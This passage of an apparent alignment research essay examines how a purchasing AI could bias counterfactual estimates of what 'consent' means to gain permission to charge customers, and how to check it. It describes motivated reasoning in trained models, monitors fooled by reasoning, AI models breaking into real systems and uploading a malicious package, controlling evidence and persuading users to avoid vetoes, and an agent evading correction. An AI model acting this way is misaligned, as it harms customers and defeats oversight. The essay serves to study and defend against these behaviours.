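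The error could also go in the other direction. If the AI worked hardest on wary people, so that 80% of them tapped and only 20% of trusting people did, the bottom row would be the same and the true share would be 27%. Without any assumption about how the two worlds are linked, the experiment is consistent with any true share from 0% to 90%.

Researchers who study how a treatment works have faced this problem for decades, because they often want to know what would happen if a treatment kept its direct effect but lost its effect on some intermediate step. Robins and colleagues imagine two studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In the first, a trial, doctors assign the drug at random, and a clinic treats a side effect that can damage sight. In the second, people choose for themselves whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. Robins and colleagues ask how well people would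 see if they made their own choice but also had the clinic. Each study measures its own effects correctly, but the two together aren't enough to answer the question, because willingness to accept treatment affects both who uses the clinic in the first study and who takes the drug in the second.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a similar example, in which an imagined gene makes people walk more slowly if they don't have knee surgery and scar worse if they do. Checking the assumption directly would take a trial that observes a person under one condition, restores everything to its earlier state and then observes the same person under the other. In the consent example, restoring the earlier state would mean making people forget everything they had learned from the AI.

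Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, conclude that neither experimental nor observational data provide any information about such cross-world quantities, so no study design can guarantee the assumption. An AI that wants a convenient answer therefore has more room to choose one than the 40% to 60% range gave it, and better experiments would not remove that room. The AI could truthfully report the bottom row and then argue that people who tap are mostly trusting.

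We can avoid the assumption by changing the question. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) examines methods that replace a person's own value in the other world with a random draw from everyone's values in that world. In the consent example, this means judging each tap by the view of a randomly chosen speaker from the world without the AI, so the answer is 45% regardless of the effect of trust. The original rule, with its threshold for all speakers, works the same way. Miles warns that such measures can show an effect that occurs in no individual. The problem for the consent rule is that 55% of speakers might have accepted taps, while the customers the AI actually charges come mostly from the other 45%.

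Robins and colleagues also propose splitting the treatment into parts that a future trial could apply separately. For a purchasing AI, the parts might be its one-tap button and its conversation, and a trial could give some towns only the button. The result would be useful, but the button itself may change what people call consent, so the trial would still not show how people would use the word without the AI.

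### Is there a figure to find?

All these errors are possible only if there is a correct figure. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that there usually isn't one when the outcome depends on chance. For a coin that nobody will ever toss, he holds that "if someone tossed it, it would land heads" is false, because it might land tails and there is no hidden fact about how the toss would have gone.

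Making the coin heavily biased does not help. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.999999 and we say that anything this likely would happen. Then each of 100 million tosses would land heads, so the coin would never land tails. But we should expect about 100 tails in that many tosses, and at least one is nearly certain, so by the same principle the coin would land tails at some point. The principle therefore contradicts itself, wherever we set the threshold for "likely".

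Word usage probably depends on chance, as the popularity of songs did in MusicLab. If so, on Hájek's view, "without the AI, 55% of speakers would have called a tap consent" is false, and so is the same sentence with any other exact figure. A self-serving AI could use this as an excuse, saying that its figure contradicts no fact.

The best reply to that excuse comes from Hájek's own account, on which counterfactuals about chances can be true, such as "if I were to jump, I would come down with very high chance". A rule could therefore let the AI act only if, without the AI, there would have been at least a 90% chance that half of all speakers called a tap "consent". If the chance would really have been 10%, an AI that acted under this rule would be wrong about that chance.

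Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, goes further and rejects the view that chancy counterfactuals are false. Kocurek treats them like claims about tomorrow's coin toss, which are unsettled today but not false for that reason. Hájek's argument assumes that "it would land heads" conflicts with "it could land tails", and that any chance of tails makes "it could land tails" true. Kocurek shows that these principles, together with some modest logical assumptions, lead to absurd results. On one way of working them out, a coin that would have some chance of landing heads could not also have some chance of landing tails, which would rule out the statements about chances that Hájek falls back on.

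Hájek has replied that claims about the future eventually get settled, while claims about what would have happened never do. Kocurek doubts that this difference makes claims about what would have happened false. But the difference matters for an AI's estimate, because it is why nobody catches an error in the estimate later. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that such claims are made true by basic facts about what would have happened, and Hájek rejects this in *Contra counterfactism*. Even if Stefánsson is right, nobody can observe these facts, so they would not help anyone check the AI's estimate. A rule about chances works on any of these views.

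### Controlling the evidence

An AI that handles most purchases can also affect how wide the range stays, because it may influence which questions surveys include, how long companies keep old records and how many people it has never reached. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly gains nothing by overwriting evidence, as in the envelope example, but an estimator that picks the most useful figure does gain from it. Suppose a survey in a region without the AI would show that unaided drift was at most 8 points, which would narrow the range to between 40% and 48% and end the AI's permission. If the AI expands into that region before anyone runs the survey, the range stays as it was and the AI keeps its permission.

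An AI that always reports its honest best estimate can still get permission more often by choosing when to gather evidence than by gathering it without regard to the result. Suppose permission requires an estimate above 50%. The AI's estimate is 49%, and a new survey is equally likely to move it to 53% or 45%. The survey is fair, since the two results average 49%. But an AI that wants permission will order it, because it then gets permission half the time instead of never. If the estimate were 51% and a survey would move it to 55% or 47%, the same AI would avoid the survey, which could only take permission away.

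### How current models handle ambiguous evidence

Experiments and incidents show that language models sometimes reason toward convenient conclusions. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer certain answers, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. In one of five set-ups, training rewarded the model for recommending a smaller payoff now, but under the principles it was supposed to recommend a larger payoff later.

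The model followed the principles less often as training went on. A larger model graded its reasoning and found that more and more of it was motivated, meaning that it worked toward a conclusion chosen in advance. In one case, the model argued around a principle about creating value by writing "I may not even need it in a year". It accepted the principle but interpreted it to allow what it already preferred, and a purchasing AI might do something similar with "consent".

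Howe and Carroll also used the original small model as a monitor. In a growing number of cases, it spotted a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A stronger monitor made this mistake in at most two of 60 cases.

Howe and Carroll acknowledge that leading labs are unlikely to train only on examples that conflict with their own principles. They also ran each experiment once, on one small model. In the main version, they asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged it to justify that answer. The trend usually persisted, though less smoothly, when they told the model simply to follow the principles.

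Evidence from much stronger models came in September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation.

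Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that session, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model doing the exercise had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the copies did not see the earlier context, and the model doing the exercise had been told in its instructions that it was offline.

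Context explains other results less well. Anthropic replayed the session and asked the model how likely it was that its target was real outside infrastructure. The model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. It had received no new evidence, only a reminder of what its first answer implied. In all the cases where the model admitted some risk and faced this question, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

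Claude Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. The question stayed open partly for that reason, which is a mild form of controlling the evidence. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide what they had done. In another incident, an internal research model did run tests, but it read 31% of the results as signs of a real system, while a separate copy read 66% of them that way. When Anthropic replayed that part of the session, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

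These results do not show which route produced the bias. Howe and Carroll's experiment supports the training route, because the habit grew with reinforcement learning. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 3% of the training episodes it checked for recent models, and the rate did not rise during training. These findings are compatible because Howe and Carroll built the conflict between reward and rules into their experiment. An AI whose reward depends on completed purchases would be closer to their set-up. Anthropic could not find a single cause. It suggests models may also have learned to assume a simulation when unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one, which would be a mistaken starting belief rather than a motive.

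Neither study asked a model to estimate how people would have used a word, and the incidents are extreme cases that Anthropic picked from hundreds of millions of transcripts. Its newer models also showed less biased reasoning. On a ten-point scale where 1 is best, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, compared with about 4 for Claude Mythos 5. So the evidence does not show that a current model would bias an estimate of counterfactual usage, or by how much.

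The consent example is harder than the hacking exercises in one respect, though, because nobody can state outright how people would have used the concept without the AI. When Anthropic added a line to the record saying explicitly that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Claude Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route in all runs, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do it instead. Weaker hints made it more likely to say that the target might be real but did not significantly change what it did. All the evidence about how people would have used the concept is of this weaker kind. Even a slight bias could matter, because an AI whose honest estimate is 49% needs only one more percentage point to reach 50%.

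## Ways to check or limit the AI's estimate

People can't catch a biased estimate of how they would have used a concept without the AI just by waiting, so they have to constrain how the AI makes the estimate or limit what it may do with the answer.

### Fix the method before the AI has a stake

An AI's designers could prevent it from picking the most convenient of ten readings by allowing it only one. For example, they could decide before deployment that it must project usage forward at the average yearly change over the previous five years. If 35% of speakers called a tap "consent" five years before deployment and 40% did at deployment, this method gives 45% five years after deployment. That is below 50%, so the AI may not rely on taps. A single reading can still be wrong by chance, but in the earlier example it wrongly reached 50% only 16% of the time, compared with 82% for the highest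 of ten.

A method fixed in advance can give the wrong figure when something unforeseen happens. If a new phone would have sped up the drift even without the AI, the true figure may be 55%, but the method still gives 45%. Projections of scientific vocabulary failed in the same way when the pandemic arrived. The designers could allow changes to the method, but then a company that wants permission will look for reasons to change it. They could reduce that risk by having someone choose the new method without knowing what figure each option gives.

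The designers could instead fix a prior and let the AI update it. Suppose they give the persuasion model a probability of 60% and the drift model 40%. Both models predict that surveys will find 70%, so, as with the forged envelope, the estimate stays at 49% however many such surveys the AI reads. If the designers had given each model 50%, the estimate would be 50% and the AI could rely on taps, so in this example the prior alone determines whether it can. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing a prior about missing data. A fixed prior also leaves no room for a model that nobody had thought of. If researchers later suspect that the AI slowed a loosening that was already under way, they must take probability away from the first two models, and Bayes' rule doesn't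 determine how much.

Choosing the simplest model that fits the data doesn't settle the estimate either. "The AI changed nothing" and "nothing would have changed without the AI" are equally simple, but they put usage without the AI at 70% and 40% respectively. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, finds no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

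The company that sells the AI has a stake in the answer, so it should not set the method or the prior alone. Manski's list of bad habits in policy analysis includes choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. A regulator, or a panel that includes consumer groups, would have less reason to do that but no better evidence about drift.

### Give the estimate to a model with no stake

The purchasing AI could pass the surveys to a separate model whose reward doesn't depend on sales. Anthropic's study of its hacking incidents suggests this could help, because separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 read the evidence very differently from the copy doing the exercise. The separate model should get the data without the purchasing AI's argument, because the small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiment approved some violations only after reading the reasoning behind them. The company must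 also be unable to replace the model for giving answers the company dislikes, because selecting models that way would bring the bias back.

This arrangement needs few resources, but it removes only errors that come from the stake. If both models learned from recent web text that already treats a tap as "consent", both may overestimate how normal that usage would have become without the AI. Averaging the estimates of more models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose ten models each have an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and half the variance is common to all of them. Their average then has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 if the errors were independent. With a thousand models, it would still be above 3.5.

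Climate scientists have long combined models in this way. Manski notes that several dozen groups run climate models and that nobody has been able to identify a best one. The average of the models often matches past climate better than the typical single model does, but this can follow from algebra alone. If two models estimate counterfactual usage at 50% and 60% and the truth is 45%, their squared errors are 25 and 225, or 125 on average. The average estimate, 55%, has a squared error of only 100, but it is still ten points too high. The squared error of an average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates.

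Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI systems will outperform humans on problems of this kind. A better model might think of a new source of data, but it can't extract information that the existing surveys don't contain.

### Act only if every possible value permits it

For climate policy, Manski advises keeping all the credible models and choosing a policy knowing that any of them may be right. Following this advice, the purchasing AI would report the whole identified set and rely on taps only if every value in it is at least 50%. Since the range is 40% to 60%, the AI would not rely on taps.

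To find the range, Manski starts with no assumptions at all about the missing data. Let y mean "would call a tap consent without the AI". We can observe y only for speakers whom the AI has not influenced, so

P(y) = P(y | observed) · P(observed) + P(y | not observed) · P(not observed)

We can estimate every term on the right from the data except P(y | not observed), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the non-users, a fifth of all speakers, are uninfluenced by the AI, and half of them call a tap consent. Then the share of all speakers who would call it consent without the AI is between 10% (0.5 × 0.2, if none of the users would) and 90% (10% + 80%, if all of them would). The width of this range always equals the share of people whose usage without the AI we cannot observe. Assumptions can narrow the range, but by Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make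 the conclusion less credible.

| Assumption | Range for counterfactual usage | May the AI rely on taps? |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the AI may have influenced everyone | 0% to 100% | No |
| The AI has not influenced non-users | 10% to 90% | No |
| Unaided drift was 0 to 20 points | 40% to 60% | No |
| Unaided drift was 0 to 8 points | 40% to 48% | No |
| Unaided drift was 12 to 20 points | 52% to 60% | Yes |

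We can also narrow a range by combining groups that we assume are alike. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients survive with a probability of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true probability is the same for all three, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest of the three ranges did not affect this result. The method is risky when an interested party chooses the groups. If the purchasing AI found one region where the range was 50% to 75% and argued that all regions were alike, the combined range would be 50% to 60% and the AI would have its permission.

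Sensitivity analysis starts from a conclusion and finds how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn it. For the consent rule, the verdict changes when unaided drift reaches 10 points, a third of the observed rise.

Epidemiologists have a standard version for confounders called the E-value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates it with a 1958 study in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.73 times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a hidden gene might cause both smoking and cancer. For an observed ratio RR, the E-value is

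RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

which is 20.95 for the smoking study. If the gene were the whole explanation, and its links to smoking and to cancer were equally strong, smokers would have to be about 21 times as likely to carry it, and carriers about 21 times as likely to get cancer. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger still.

In the consent example, 75% of users and 50% of non-users call a tap consent after five years. The ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.37. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends comparing the figure with known associations, and here the comparison weakens the case that the AI caused the difference. Before deployment the shares were 42.5% and 30%, a ratio of 1.42, which has an E-value of 2.19. No AI existed then, so confounders of that strength must already have been present. They need not be a single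 trait such as trust in apps. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out that a large E-value is less reassuring when a whole group of confounders could act together.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum devised a similar test for matched pairs. It measures how much the odds of receiving the treatment could differ between two people who look alike in the data without changing the study's conclusion. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) applied it to Chilean pupils who had repeated a school year and found that the odds could differ by 34%. Neither test accounts for interference, in which users pass the AI's influence on to non-users and a comparison of the two groups understates its effect.

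### The price of caution

A rule that lets the AI act only when every value in the range permits it will often forbid actions that people would have accepted. Carroll and colleagues found that their most cautious objective often allowed only inaction. Because the range widens with time, the rule would also get stricter as the old surveys aged. There may be no old survey for cases that exist only because of the AI, such as a standing instruction to buy groceries, so the AI might never get permission.

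How much this matters depends on what is lost if the purchasing AI doesn't assume it has permission. It can ask the customer instead, which loses some sales. Suppose asking is worth 0, a legitimate one-tap purchase +1, and a wrongful charge −5. Under the maximin criterion, which means choosing the action with the best worst case, the AI would ask.

Manski prefers to look at regret, the gap between what an action achieves and the best achievable in the same circumstances. By this measure too, the AI should ask, because its regret could be as high as 5 if it relies on taps but at most 1 if it asks. If it can treat customers differently, it minimizes its worst-case regret, at 5/6, by using taps for one purchase in six and asking for the rest. Splitting cases this way works well for a doctor choosing between two uncertain treatments, but it fits consent badly, because asking five customers does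 not compensate a sixth who never agreed to a charge. The calculation also assumes that what happens to one customer doesn't affect the others, but every accepted tap may help make taps normal.

Besides preventing wrongful charges, the cautious rule gives the AI a reason to pay for surveys that could narrow the range, because a wide range forbids it from acting. An AI that may instead pick a value from the range benefits from keeping it wide. The incentive to pay for surveys may end once the AI has permission to act, since further surveys could then cause it to lose that permission.

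### Calibrate on words the AI had no reason to shift

To narrow the range, researchers could measure how much the use of other words drifted over the same five years, choosing words that make no difference to the AI's sales. As with "consent", they would ask people about the same borderline cases before and after. If those words drifted by 0 to 8 points, and "consent" would have done the same, counterfactual usage is between 40% and 48%. Taps are still ruled out, but now because of evidence about drift. Under the wider range, they were ruled out only because nobody knew what usage would have been.

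Epidemiologists use the same idea when they study an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes studies in which elderly people who had a flu vaccine were much less likely to die the following season. Jackson and colleagues checked the months before flu began to spread, when the vaccine could hardly matter, and found an even larger difference, probably because healthier people were getting vaccinated more often. The textbook presents this as more convincing evidence than an older check, which found that smoking had almost no effect on car accidents. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer would be unlikely to affect driving, so the accident figures could not have revealed it.

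As with the podcast words, researchers can't be sure that a comparison word is both similar to "consent" and unaffected by the AI. "Receipt" is like the car accidents. The AI probably hasn't changed how people use it, but the new phones and scandals over hidden charges that change "consent" may not affect it either. Whether a nod counts as consent to a blood test is a closer comparison because it shares more of the pressures on "consent". But an AI that has loosened the word for purchases may have loosened it there too, and the measured drift would then be too high an estimate of the drift without the AI.

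Suppose there are 20 suitable comparison words. If "consent" were drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that it would have drifted further than all 20 is 1 in 21, or about 5%. But the AI's designers picked "consent" because cases of it are disputed. Disputed words may drift faster than undisputed ones, or the people arguing over them may keep their meanings from changing, and undisputed words are only weak evidence of which to expect.

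The choice of words can also skew the estimate toward the result the chooser wants. Suppose the drift of 200 candidate words is normally distributed, with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 4. A random sample would put counterfactual usage near 44%, but the 20 words that drifted most would average about 11 points of drift and put it at 51%. So the researchers should fix the list of candidates before anyone measures their drift, and then choose the sample at random.

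### Score the estimator where the AI was absent

If a company withholds the AI from randomly chosen towns, it can test the estimator there. The estimator uses records made before deployment to forecast how residents of each town use the concept, and researchers then ask the residents. Suppose the true figure is 45% and the average of ten towns has a standard error of 2.5 points. An estimator that always assumes fast drift forecasts 55%, and an honest one forecasts 45%. The first would come closer only if the towns averaged more than 50%, which has about a 2% chance of happening.

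The test fails if the AI's influence reaches the towns. For example, if half of the indirect influence does, the towns average 55%, and the biased estimator gets the perfect score. Scoring on individuals who live among users is worse, since 65% of them say a tap counts as consent under both the drift model and the persuasion model. An estimator trained on their answers would learn to predict how people use the concept in a society where AI is widespread. Manski criticises a similar habit among economists, who often replace the quantity they need with one they can estimate precisely.

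Testing the estimator on years before the AI existed avoids the leak, as the placebo tests on scientific abstracts did, but those years may not resemble the present. In either kind of test, as in counterfactual oversight, the estimator must have no information about which forecasts people will check.

### Find out what the AI believes

If an AI deliberately reports 55% when its own best estimate is 45%, a way to uncover the 45% estimate would help more than better statistics. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their distinction between two kinds of reporter (a system that answers questions about what a model knows). A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available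 to them.

Suppose we train a reporter on questions that reviewers can check, such as how many customers disputed their charges last month. A direct translator and a human simulator would both answer these correctly, so training doesn't favor either. Then we ask about counterfactual usage. The direct translator reports the AI's own estimate, 45%. The human simulator answers 55%, because it predicts that a reviewer who had read the AI's well-argued case for fast drift would believe that. We can't tell from the reporter's record which kind we have trained, because the two differ only on questions that nobody can check.

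Researchers have had some success in simpler cases. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments on models that give wrong answers on purpose, in which a simple classifier recovered the correct answers from the models' internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Models in one family, for instance, replied as if they knew the user was a woman but denied knowing this when asked. The methods that worked best in all settings involved writing the opening of the model's reply and letting the model continue. In these experiments, though, the researchers knew the secret, so they could tell when a method had found it.

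Asking the AI directly may often be the simplest method. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from a large number of their responses, then tested how well a single question about probability could replace that inference. For the best models, one answer gave over 90% of the full inference's predictive performance, but weak models did much worse. This is encouraging for the purchasing AI, provided that it isn't shading its answers. If it shaded all of them in the same direction, the belief inferred from many responses would be shaded too.

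Introspection may be harder for language than for other subjects. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to the relevant sentences. If the models could introspect, a model's answers would predict its own probabilities better than they predicted the probabilities of another model with nearly the same knowledge. The models failed this test. They were older models, but a model's statement about how people use "consent" may likewise be a poor guide to what it has learned about that use.

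Even a perfect reading of the AI's beliefs would expose only deliberate bias. Training could lead an AI to assume fast drift and sincerely believe 55%, or a company could select an honest model because that model believes 55%. The direct translator would report 55% in both cases.

### Check the answers against each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the true answers or the model's beliefs. When the true answers to several questions must satisfy some relation, a model whose answers break that relation is wrong about at least one of them. For example, Argentina must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has at least one probability wrong.

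Researchers checked a chess program far stronger than any human for contradictions in its estimates. The estimates were usually consistent, but in rare cases rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated winning chances by up to 69%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was tested on forecasts of events and their opposites. In 10.9% of the pairs, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.2. When GPT-4 was told to consider both versions of the question, that fell to 2.9%, but contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. These figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the finding that fixing one kind of contradiction does not necessarily fix another is probably more durable.

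The most useful check for the consent rule would be to ask one copy of the AI to estimate counterfactual usage for the company and another to estimate it for customers who dispute their charges. The true figure is the same in both cases. If the copies answer 55% and 42%, at least one of them is wrong, and the gap measures how much the AI shifts its estimate to favor the side it works for. An AI that relied only on the evidence would give both sides the same estimate, such as 49%.

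An estimator can pass the check and still be wrong. One that always assumes 3 points of drift a year gives both parties 55% and never contradicts itself, even if the true drift was different. Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model because it passes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions a trader could exploit. Forecasts adjusted this way can agree with each other and still all be too high.

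Fluri and colleagues say their method does not suit predictions that influence what they predict. That problem is milder here than in most forecasting, because publishing an estimate can't change what people would have done without the AI. But it can change what they do next, which would affect the survey results that later estimates use.

### Let present people overrule the estimate

All these checks could fail at once, which is a reason to let people tell the AI to stop. Suppose customers discover hidden charges, and the share who call a tap consent falls from 70% to 35%. The counterfactual rule excludes this change because the AI caused it. If a majority of current speakers could veto taps, the AI would have to stop whether its estimate was 45%, 55% or 60%.

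But the veto protects least when the AI has been most persuasive, because the present speakers who hold it are the people the AI has been talking to. If it has persuaded 70% of them that a tap is consent, they won't use the veto, however wrong the estimate is. The veto also gives the AI an incentive to persuade them. Under the counterfactual rule alone it gained nothing from persuasion, but with the veto it gains by keeping people content.

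The damage is smaller if people can veto but not grant permission. The AI then needs both an estimate of at least 50% and no veto, so persuading people can never get it more than the estimate alone would allow. This is safer, but it also stops people from accepting taps for good reasons. If they have used taps for five years, understand the terms and are happy with the results, taps are still forbidden at an estimate of 45%, even if 70% of them want taps. Letting people grant permission as well would fix this, but the AI could then gain permission by changing what people mean, as it could under the original deferential definition.

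Everitt and colleagues propose letting users replace the counterfactual method if it causes trouble, but whether this works depends on how the AI plans. In their gridworld of rocks and diamonds, an agent that accounts for future changes to its goal avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because being corrected would hinder its current goal. An agent that plans as if its current goal will never change accepts the correction, but it also has no reason to protect its goal from accidental changes, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on the circumstances.

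The second design lets users switch the AI to its current reward function. In the consent example, that function would be based on what speakers mean now, so the figure would rise from the AI's estimate of 55% to 70%. Users who switched because they distrusted the estimate would have given the AI firmer permission than before. They would need a third option, such as a fixed list of forbidden actions or the usage figure from the day of deployment, and someone would have to prepare it before the AI had talked to many people.
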